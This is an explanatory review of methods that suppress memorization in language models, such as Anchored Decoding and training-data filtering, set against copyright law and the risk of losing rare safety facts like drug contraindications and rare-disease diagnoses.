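The developer chooses an allowance of k nats per token. Tokens on which the models agree cost almost nothing, and the method saves what they leave unspent. The budget for token number t is

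budget = max(0, k × t − nats already spent − debt)

The debt is a penalty for prompts that seem likely to trigger copying. Copying tends to begin early in a response, typically when the prompt is the opening of a text the risky model has memorized. The risky model then usually assigns some words in the prompt a much higher probability than the safe model does. For each token in the prompt, the method calculates the logarithm of the ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's. The debt is the average of the five largest values.

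If the risky model gave each of those five tokens a probability of 50% and the safe model gave each 0.5%, the debt would be ln(100), or 4.6 nats. With an allowance of one nat per token, the first four tokens of the response would come from the safe model alone.

He and colleagues found that this scheme gave a better trade-off between copying and usefulness than three simpler ones: a fixed limit for every token with no saving, a version without the debt, and a version that granted the whole budget at the start.

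### Why short facts are cheaper than long passages

For any single token, a rare fact looks much like copied text, because in both cases the risky model assigns the token a high probability and the safe model assigns it a low one. But a long copied passage needs many such tokens, while a fact may need only one or two.

Suppose the allowance is one nat per token, there is no debt, and the models have agreed on everything so far, using none of the budget. By the sixth token the budget is 6 nats, enough to raise the probability of drug B's name from 0.1% to 90%. Fifty such tokens in a row would use about 295 nats, but a response of 200 tokens, the maximum length in the experiments, receives only 200. Once the accumulated budget is used up, the probability of each further token can rise only to about 22%, and the chance of getting the next ten right is less than one in three million.

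In practice, unused allowance builds up more slowly, because the models' predictions also differ on ordinary wording. Vijayavallabh found that imitating a risky model on ordinary prompts used an average of about 0.86 nats per token, with TinyComma as the safe model. An allowance of one nat per token then leaves only 0.14 to save, and the savings cover the name of drug B from about the 36th token instead of the sixth. With an allowance of three nats, the name is covered from the third token.

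The method therefore works badly when the answer comes first. If a user asks which drug to avoid and the model replies with just the name, the first token has a budget of at most k nats. A debt makes this worse, and He and colleagues note that rare names in a prompt can cause one by accident. The model could then answer a question about an obscure drug with the safe model's guess. A developer might avoid this by having the model restate the question first, so that the budget can grow before the answer.

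Results on TriviaQA, where answers are short, fit this explanation. Anchored Decoding scored 61.8% in Vijayavallabh's test, but only with an allowance of 20 nats per token. At that allowance, it passes the risky model's output through unchanged.

The method also fails when a user needs a long quotation from the model's memory, such as the exact wording of a law. Supplying the document in the prompt should help, because the safe model then has the text too and assigns the quotation a much higher probability.

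A budget designed for long passages also doesn't protect short secrets. If the safe model gives each digit of a phone number a probability of 10%, raising that to 90% uses about 1.8 nats per digit. If the budget grows by one nat per token and none has been used, a response could include a memorized ten-digit number starting at about the ninth token. He et al. suggest privacy as a future use of their method, but this would require a much smaller budget, which would also block rare facts.

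### Results on Llama 3.1 70B

To measure copying, He and colleagues gave the models excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels to continue, and compared the continuations with the originals on six measures of overlap. The safe model's output also overlaps slightly with any novel, because all English text shares common phrases. The researchers therefore reported copying reduction as the share of the gap between the risky and safe models that a method closes.

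FActScore measured factuality on biographies of 183 people by checking each claim against web search results. A language model rated the fluency of the novel continuations from 1 to 5.

They compared Anchored Decoding with several other output constraints, including MemFree and two that also combine models:

- TokenSwap takes the probabilities of a fixed list of common words, such as "the", "of" and "before", from a small model and leaves all other probabilities unchanged.
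- CP-Fuse balances two models so that the output stays close to both. Its designers intended it for two equally capable models trained on separate data, so that no protected text is in both.

The table gives each method's highest factuality among settings that reduced copying by at least 75%. The reductions are calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Method | Factuality | Fluency | Copying reduction |
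|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, unconstrained | 0.52 | 4.0 | 0% |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.0 | 80% |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.8 | 93% |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.2 | 90% |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.2 | 97% |
| TinyComma 1.8B, the safe model | 0.09 | 3.0 | 100% |

Anchored Decoding matched the unconstrained model, since a difference of 0.01 is within the variation between runs. But it also suppressed the least copying of the four methods in this table, so the comparison is not yet fair. Its results at other allowances make a closer match possible:

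| Allowance (nats per token) | Copying reduction | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99% | 0.24 |
| 1 | over 99% | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | over 99% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.53 |

At three nats per token, Anchored Decoding reduced copying about as much as TokenSwap and scored 0.53 on factuality, compared with TokenSwap's 0.44. At two nats, it reduced copying slightly more than CP-Fuse and scored 0.52, compared with CP-Fuse's 0.20. Its higher factuality therefore doesn't come from weaker suppression. It also had the highest factuality at the 75% threshold with five other pairs of models.

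The experiment tested some of the competing methods under harsher conditions than they would face in normal use. CP-Fuse had to combine a strong model with a weak one, which it was not designed to do. MemFree needed n = 3 to reach the threshold, and its blocklist for the biographies came from Wikipedia. It therefore blocked any three-token sequence from passages likely to be about the person, which makes even a place of birth hard to state. A developer who only wanted to protect novels would not put Wikipedia on the blocklist, so MemFree's score of 0.37 probably overstates the harm to factual accuracy.

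Anchored Decoding had little effect on most other tasks. With the constraint set at 1.5 nats per token, Llama solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems, compared with 50.6% without it. Its score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness was 30.3% with the constraint and 30.0% without. Its summaries of news articles matched the reference summaries somewhat less well, and generation was about 1.1 times slower. Instructing the model not to reproduce copyrighted text, instead of constraining it, closed only about 15% of the copying gap.

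### Rare people

He and colleagues also grouped the biographies by how rare the person is, from very rare to very frequent. Factuality rose in every group as the allowance increased. It recovered quickly for frequent people, but for rare people it rose more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. They describe this pattern without giving figures for each group.

The final score is lower for rare people because Llama itself is unreliable about them, not because of the method. The method probably does cause at least part of the slower recovery. The safe model did about equally badly on all groups, so it offered little help with any of them, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress rare facts that copyright does not protect. The loss at strict settings is therefore likely to be larger than average for rare people.

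When the budget is too small for a fact, the method falls back towards the safe model, which often supplies something false. For example, when asked for a biography of the South Korean singer IU, the safe model described an American man who belonged to the Black Eyed Peas. With a budget of 0.5 nats per token, the combined system described IU as a woman born in Los Angeles. With one nat per token, it gave her birthplace as Seoul, and with two, its text was the same as the unconstrained model's.

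FActScore also misses part of the possible harm, because it doesn't penalize a biography for omitting a rare fact. The groups are based on how frequent people are rather than how frequent facts are, so a rare fact about a famous person counts as frequent.

A better safe model would reduce the loss. In tests, He and colleagues found that the constraint did less harm with stronger safe models, since their predictions were closer to the risky model's. A developer could also train the safe model on openly licensed text about rare but important subjects. If TinyComma had learned the warning about drug B from such a text, the constraint would hardly affect that warning.

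### What the budget guarantees

Anchored Decoding provably stays within its budget, but this is a useful protection only if the budget is small compared with what copying requires. Vijayavallabh worked out that reproducing a passage with certainty requires a budget equal to its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the safe model gives it. If the budget is at least that large, a system could print the passage every time and still satisfy near access-freeness.

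Real passages are cheaper to copy than the earlier example of fifty unlikely tokens, because even a weak model can predict many of their words. Across 758 passages from copyrighted books, the median cost of a 50-token stretch was about 160 nats, or 3.2 nats per token. The total budget grows with the length of the response:

| Allowance (nats per token) | Budget for 200 tokens | Highest probability allowed for a typical 50-token stretch |
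|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 nats | 63% |
| 1 | 200 nats | 100% |
| 3 | 600 nats | 100% |

A budget of three nats per token was large enough to allow any of the 758 passages to be copied, so the settings that preserve Llama's factuality give no guarantee against copying them. The 0.5 setting gives a weak guarantee, but factuality there was only 0.24.

The model doesn't necessarily copy when there is no guarantee. With an allowance of three nats per token, about 1% of the continuations that He and colleagues tested overlapped heavily with the original novel, compared with 23% for the unconstrained model. In Vijayavallabh's tests of nine pairs of safe and memorizing models, copying began only when the allowance per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the average amount that a token in the protected passages used, and by then the guarantee no longer held. The method accounted for its budget correctly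 in more than 100,000 responses, so the problem is what the budget means rather than how the method enforces it.

Ordinary writing also uses up the budget. Imitating the risky model for 200 tokens of ordinary text uses about 171 nats, more than a typical 50-token copy does. A budget that covers the risky model's normal style throughout a response is therefore also large enough for a copied passage.

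A fixed total budget would restore the guarantee but leave little room for rare facts. To limit the probability of a typical 50-token stretch to 10%, the budget for the whole response would have to be about 16 nats. Each rare fact uses 5.9 nats, so the response could include only two, and only if the rest of it used very little.

Part of the weakness comes from the KL divergence, which limits an average. A stricter measure limits how much more likely any single response can become. Under that measure, a budget of 100 nats keeps the probability of the typical stretch below about 10⁻²⁵. Raising the probability of drug B from 0.1% to 90% uses ln(900), or 6.8 nats, so the budget covers up to 14 such facts, though ordinary text also uses some of it. He and colleagues tested a version of their method with this measure and found a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factuality.

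Vijayavallabh proposes a different approach, called selection, in which the safe model writes several responses and a scoring program picks one. With n responses, selection can make any text at most n times as likely as under the safe model, so the budget is only ln(n) for a response of any length, or 4.2 nats for 64 responses. In tests with an uncontaminated safe model, selection never reproduced a protected passage exactly or nearly exactly.

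In the main comparison, language models acting as judges preferred responses chosen by selection over a single response from the safe model. Anchored Decoding with an allowance of 0.5 nats showed no such improvement there, but it did when Vijayavallabh used He and colleagues' sampling settings with a smaller risky model.

But selection can't supply a rare fact the safe model lacks. Its factuality on biographies was no better than the safe model's and lower than Anchored Decoding's at every allowance. On TriviaQA it scored 19.0%, compared with 61.8% for Anchored Decoding at the setting that lets the risky model answer freely. Vijayavallabh concludes that neither method provides both a checkable guarantee and knowledge the safe model lacks.

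### Facts and stored copies in copyright law

Copyright law affects whether blocking output is enough. In the United States, copyright protects the original expression of facts but not the facts themselves, as the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). A model may therefore state that drugs A and B are dangerous together, even if it learned this from a protected leaflet. An output constraint can follow this distinction by blocking the leaflet's wording and allowing the warning. If it also suppresses the warning, it withholds a fact that copyright law doesn't require the developer to remove.

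Near access-freeness is not a legal standard, and according to He and colleagues, meeting it doesn't establish that an output is lawful. They also say that near access-freeness depends on the safe model's training data being free of protected text. Even openly licensed web pages may quote famous lines from protected books.

Output constraints also leave any stored copy in the weights, which could be a problem under a November 2025 Munich ruling. The music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's use of song lyrics. The court treated both the lyrics memorized in the model and their appearance in its answers as reproduction, according to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. It accepted that an exception for text and data mining covers copies made while preparing training data, but did not extend that exception to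 training the model. Hogan Lovells reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. It again found that a memorized work inside a model is a reproduction that the exception doesn't cover. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, relatively simple prompts were enough to make the model reproduce the songs. The court ordered Suno to stop storing six songs "as parameters or other data structures inside the model", as PPC Land put it. JUVE Patent reported soon afterward that the ruling was not yet enforceable.

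The Munich judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a picture or song in compressed and slightly altered form. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that this directly contradicts the English decision on Stable Diffusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the German ruling on OpenAI stretches the meaning of "reproduction" too far and undermines the purpose of the EU's exception for text and data mining.

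The Munich court inferred from the models' outputs that they stored copies, so an effective output constraint would make such copies harder to prove. But it would not remove them, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the constraint.

A developer who has to remove the copy itself must change what the model stores. The German cases concern lyrics and music, not facts, so the developer would ideally remove the protected wording and keep every fact learned from it. No method has yet been shown to do this reliably for facts that appear in only one text.

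## Rare knowledge that safety depends on

Some rare facts matter far more than others. Little happens if a model forgets an obscure singer's birthday, but a patient on drug A could be seriously harmed if the model forgets the warning about taking it with drug B. Suppression is most likely to remove facts like this warning, which are short, arbitrary and recorded in few places. Systems can partly make up for the loss by looking such facts up, provided they check a source that contains them.

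The experiments on the curvature edit, the Goldfish loss and Anchored Decoding mostly tested models on general facts, such as trivia and biographies. The effect of these methods on safety knowledge must therefore be inferred, and that effect depends on the form in which people need the knowledge.

| Form | Examples | Suppression most likely to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Legal duties, prescribed warning phrases, some emergency procedures | Output constraints, the Goldfish loss, edits aimed at recitation |
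| Arbitrary value | Dose limits, toxic thresholds, interactions with no known mechanism | Strict differential privacy, memorization sinks, broad edits to the weights |
| Conclusion from general principles | Interactions that a shared enzyme explains, a dose worked out from body weight | Methods that also damage arithmetic or general ability |

Exact wording matters when, for example, a safety officer needs to know whether an employer "shall" or "may" report an accident. A developer can leave public laws and labels off a blocklist, but Anchored Decoding has no blocklist, so it would restrict statutes too. Famous legal texts may survive suppression, as the US Constitution did in Apertus. Local law is more at risk, and Badhe and colleagues report that models often make things up about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. Most emergency advice, such as how to treat a burn,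 needs the right steps in the right order but not exact wording.

A model can state an arbitrary value in any wording, but it has to get the number or name right. Suppressing memorization especially affects numbers because they are hard to guess. Strict differential privacy, for example, allows reliable yes-or-no answers about a fact that appears only once in the training data, but not reliable recall of a specific dose limit.

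Conclusions drawn from general principles should survive best, but they can still go wrong. The curvature edit also damaged arithmetic, so a model edited this way might recall the dose limit per kilogram but miscalculate the dose for a child.

### How many drug interactions a model can work out

Suppressing memorization could harm a model's knowledge of drug interactions, because general principles may not explain most of them. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked 565,731 known interactions between 1,900 approved drugs against a drug database. Only about a third had a recorded link between the two drugs that could explain the interaction, such as a shared enzyme or a shared target in the body.

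They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to judge whether two drugs interact. In the hardest test, neither drug had appeared in any interaction used for training, but the prompt contained facts about both from the database. The model detected 89% to 93% of the interactions with a recorded link and only 40% to 62% of the others. It did worst on interactions that had no recorded link and in which one drug changes the level of the other in the body. It scored 0.60 at telling these from random pairs of drugs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

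The study did not vary how often an interaction appears in text, so it doesn't measure the effect of rarity. A missing link in the database also doesn't prove that no mechanism exists. But for many interactions, basic facts about each drug were not enough for this model. It would have had to store the interaction itself or look it up.

### Accuracy on rare diseases

The evidence on rare diseases is more direct. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 model configurations the clinical findings of real patients, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. They counted a disease as ultra-rare if it affects fewer than about one person in 100,000. The table shows how often the correct disease came first for some of the models and for two tools that compare a patient's findings with curated disease profiles.

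| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical model) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| Exomiser (diagnostic tool) | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| The researchers' own lookup tool | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Larger models kept much more of their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that small models fail to learn rare tasks. Letting DeepSeek-V4-Pro reason before answering added about 2 points on the ultra-rare cases it answered both with and without reasoning.

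However, a rare disease may be the subject of many articles. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, the gap remained, but they had too few such pairs to draw a firm conclusion. Some diseases also contributed many patients, and weighting every disease equally shrank the gap for the small models to a factor of two to six.

*MIMIC-RD* (2026) took its cases from clinical notes, and four medical students checked the rare diseases mentioned in them. Badhe and colleagues cite it as showing that open models missed about 60% of the rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant findings.

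### Warnings that few texts mention

A fact can also be rare even though its subject is well known. Many texts explain what a common drug treats, but fewer state who must not take it. For example, people with myasthenia gravis must not take the antibiotic ciprofloxacin because it can worsen their muscle weakness. Doctors call such a condition a contraindication. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) measured this difference in coverage for 574 drugs. Wikipedia's articles on the drugs named 20.3% of the diseases they treat but only 9.8% of their contraindications. In abstracts of medical research papers, the figures were 26.3% and 11.4%.

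The researchers then tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on five-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on questions about what a drug treats rose from 31.5% for the smallest model to 49.8% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on questions about contraindications never exceeded 27.2%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Rarity is probably only part of the explanation. Even among facts that Wikipedia names, the largest model got 84.2% of drug uses right but only 40.0% of contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles put a drug's uses at the beginning and bury its warnings in long lists. They couldn't check what was in the models' training data, and all the models are small by current standards.

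### False answers and silent gaps

A model that lacks a warning about combining drugs A and B may indicate that its information is incomplete, and the user can then ask a pharmacist. It may instead generate the false claim that the drugs are safe together, which is usually worse because the user has no reason to check and may act on the answer. The model may also describe drug A at length but omit the warning. This can be almost as harmful as a false answer if the user assumes the list of precautions is complete.

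Rayeed and colleagues found large differences in how models fail. They asked four models 406 harder questions about contraindications, with closely related diseases as the wrong options and an extra option for "not enough information":

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
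| Granite-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% |

OLMo has the highest accuracy, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Granite. A test that reports only accuracy would rank OLMo above Granite, even though Granite would be safer for a patient who trusts whatever the model says. Tests of suppression could have the same problem, because suppression does less harm if it turns correct answers into "I don't know" than if it turns them into false claims, as private training seems to have done in VaultGemma.

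Declining to answer can also cause harm. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its prediction than when they had no system, because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

There is also a limit to what declining can achieve. If a model would be right in a share p of all cases and answers only a share c of them, then

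accuracy on the answered cases ≤ min(1, p/c)

Llama 3.1 8B identified 4.6% of the ultra-rare diseases. Even if its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, and it answered only the 10% of cases in which it was most confident, at most 46% of those answers could be right. In practice, Jiang and colleagues found that models were badly overconfident on ultra-rare diseases. Better confidence estimates could prevent some of the false answers that suppression causes, but they can't restore the correct answers it removes.

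### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even when the fact is stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storage from recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in Wikipedia. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without that text. Two questions asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at that venue. The model had to answer each question correctly in more than half of its attempts.

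The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. The difference was larger for rare facts, meaning those from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

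Models designed to think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly when they were allowed to think. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. The questions didn't require several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall what it has already stored.

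Small models, by contrast, may not store the facts at all. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. The results for large models may also be too optimistic for drug warnings, because facts on even an unpopular Wikipedia page may appear elsewhere on the web, while a warning in an obscure leaflet may not.

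A suppression method can lower accuracy either by deleting a fact or by making it harder to recall. Some facts that models could no longer recall after the curvature edit may still be in the weights. Researchers could check this by letting the edited model think before answering or by giving it the text that originally surrounded the fact. If the answer returned, a developer might be able to restore a lost drug warning without retraining the model, but a private phone number could also be recovered the same way.

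Calderon and colleagues' test of whether a model stores a fact resembles a test of recitation, so a model that refuses to continue its training text might appear to have lost a fact that it still stores. Their second version partly avoids this problem by ending the original text with a direct question.

### What lookup restores

A model doesn't need to remember a warning if it can read it in a reliable source. The curvature edit mostly preserved this ability, and Rayeed and colleagues found that models use written warnings as well as other medical facts they are given. When three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were given a passage that named the right condition, their accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on uses. This test was easier than a real search because, when the text mentioned the answer or a related disease, the researchers built the passage around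 that mention.

Where a system looks for contraindications also matters. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug labels included 22.9% of the contraindications in the database, about the same as the share of uses (23.7%). Both shares are low partly because the database lists very specific forms of a disease. The "Contraindications" section of the labels contained only 2.6% of the contraindications. Most of those in the labels were in other sections, such as warnings and precautions, so a system that searches only the "Contraindications" section would miss them.

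Replacing the general passage with one from the label raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8% on the 135 questions where the label named the right condition. On the other 211 questions, accuracy fell from 17.1% to about 12%, so the overall gain across all 346 was only about 3 percentage points.

Lookup also did best on ultra-rare diseases in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, but its lead is uncertain because some disease profiles came from the same publications as the patients' records. The 25.6% in the table reflects the milder of two corrections for this overlap. The stricter correction lowered it to 5.2%, well below DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

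### Where lookup fails

A system can't find what its sources or its search method leave out. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a search tool proposes 30 possible diagnoses and a language model then ranks them. For 340 patients (30%), the correct disease was not among the 30, so the language model could not choose it. Another tool, LIRICAL, included the correct disease in its top 30 for 183 of these patients, so more than half of the misses were due to the particular search tool.

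Recall can fill some of these gaps. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) combines a language model with Phenomizer, a tool that matches findings to disease profiles. When Phenomizer's first choice was wrong, the language model ranked the correct disease first in 18.3% of cases. The paper suggests that the language model can add the most when a disease's profile is thin. A developer who suppresses rare facts and relies on lookup to replace them would lose this backup for cases where lookup fails.

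A system may also fail to notice that its sources contain no answer. Some systems judge this from the gap between the scores of the top two search results. Jiang and colleagues removed relevant abstracts from a collection of scientific papers and tested three signals for detecting that none was left. The score gap performed worst, although it was good at indicating whether the top result was correct. Rayeed and colleagues' models did better in this respect, declining to answer much more often when a passage didn't mention the condition.

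The hardest failure to prevent is the model answering without searching. Having it search whenever it is unsure may not prevent this, because Guo and Li showed that a model short of memory can be as confident in some false claims as in true ones. Rayeed and colleagues propose deciding by topic, so that the model checks official labels and drug databases for every question about drug safety, however confident it is.

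This works if the system recognizes the question as one about safety. Suppose a patient asks what to take for a cold and mentions in passing that they are on drug A. A model that has lost the memory that drug A has dangerous interactions may recommend a remedy containing drug B without checking it. A developer can reduce the risk by automatically checking every drug in a conversation against a database, but not every kind of hazard has such a database.

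### Removing hazardous knowledge on purpose

Developers worry that models could help people misuse biology, so they sometimes want a model to lack the relevant knowledge. One way to do this is to remove texts containing it before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a milder version passed such documents to a classifier, which kept the ones it judged harmless.

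O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without comparing it with the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests, including school and college biology, changed little. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still answer when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could therefore give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

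Filtering out hazardous knowledge can also remove harmless knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier reached only 44% precision when set to catch 98% of the target documents, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. These could include a food-hygiene leaflet that names several germs. If the leaflet were the only source for some piece of advice, the model would never learn that advice, and general benchmarks would probably not reveal the loss. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may have effects that standard tests miss, but they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

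Filtering a subject out of the training data can also make a model worse at legitimate work on that subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes ESM3-open, a protein model whose developers left many viral proteins out of its training data. The model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but lost little accuracy on other proteins.

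### Medicine as a test case

Small models learn too little about hazardous subjects for researchers to measure how much knowledge was lost, so some experiments remove ordinary medical knowledge instead. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents with removing only medical tokens. One version of its token method works like the Goldfish loss, except that a classifier chooses the skipped tokens by topic.

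Filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and did not affect scores in other subjects. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. Some of their replies were nonsense, but others were fluent and false, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. Removing knowledge from the training data therefore isn't enough to make a model's replies acknowledge that the knowledge is missing.

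In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents. They compared it with filtering alone and with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of medical text. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns show how much higher the loss on correct answers was than for a model trained on all the data. The last column shows how much medical text it took for each model to predict such text as well as the model trained on all the data.

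| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Compared with document filtering alone, DETER did much more damage to the model's knowledge of medicine and only slightly more to its knowledge of biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. Its effect also took about 20 times as much training to undo. But that training used only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the model originally, so anyone with the weights and some medical papers could still reverse much of the effect.

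Shilov and colleagues' method resembles memorization sinks but separates knowledge by topic. Training on texts labeled as biology changes only a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes afterward. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss on other subjects, including related ones such as medicine and chemistry. It required about 6% more computing power.

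### Why removing a topic is different

Suppressing memorization would be a poor way to remove hazardous knowledge, because it mostly removes rare details, whatever the topic, and keeps what many documents share. A dangerous technique described in dozens of papers could survive while a warning found in one leaflet disappeared. Filtering a topic removes both its common and its rare facts and largely leaves other topics alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new language model, describes removing duplicate texts to reduce memorization and filtering out harmful content in a separate step.

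Filtering also requires someone to define the topic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. A developer who can define the topic has information that Feldman's learner lacks, and could use the same kind of information to exempt drug labels and safety regulations from suppression.

Models can also recognize a missing topic more easily than scattered missing facts. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with medical tokens hidden entirely learned to refuse about twice as many of these questions as an unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more of the ordinary requests. The researchers suggest that it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine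 from another.

If a model has lost only the rare warnings about drugs it otherwise knows well, all the words in a question about one of these drugs will be familiar. Training it to decline or search in exactly those cases would probably be much harder, so it is safer to have it look up the answer to every drug safety question, including those it could have answered from memory.
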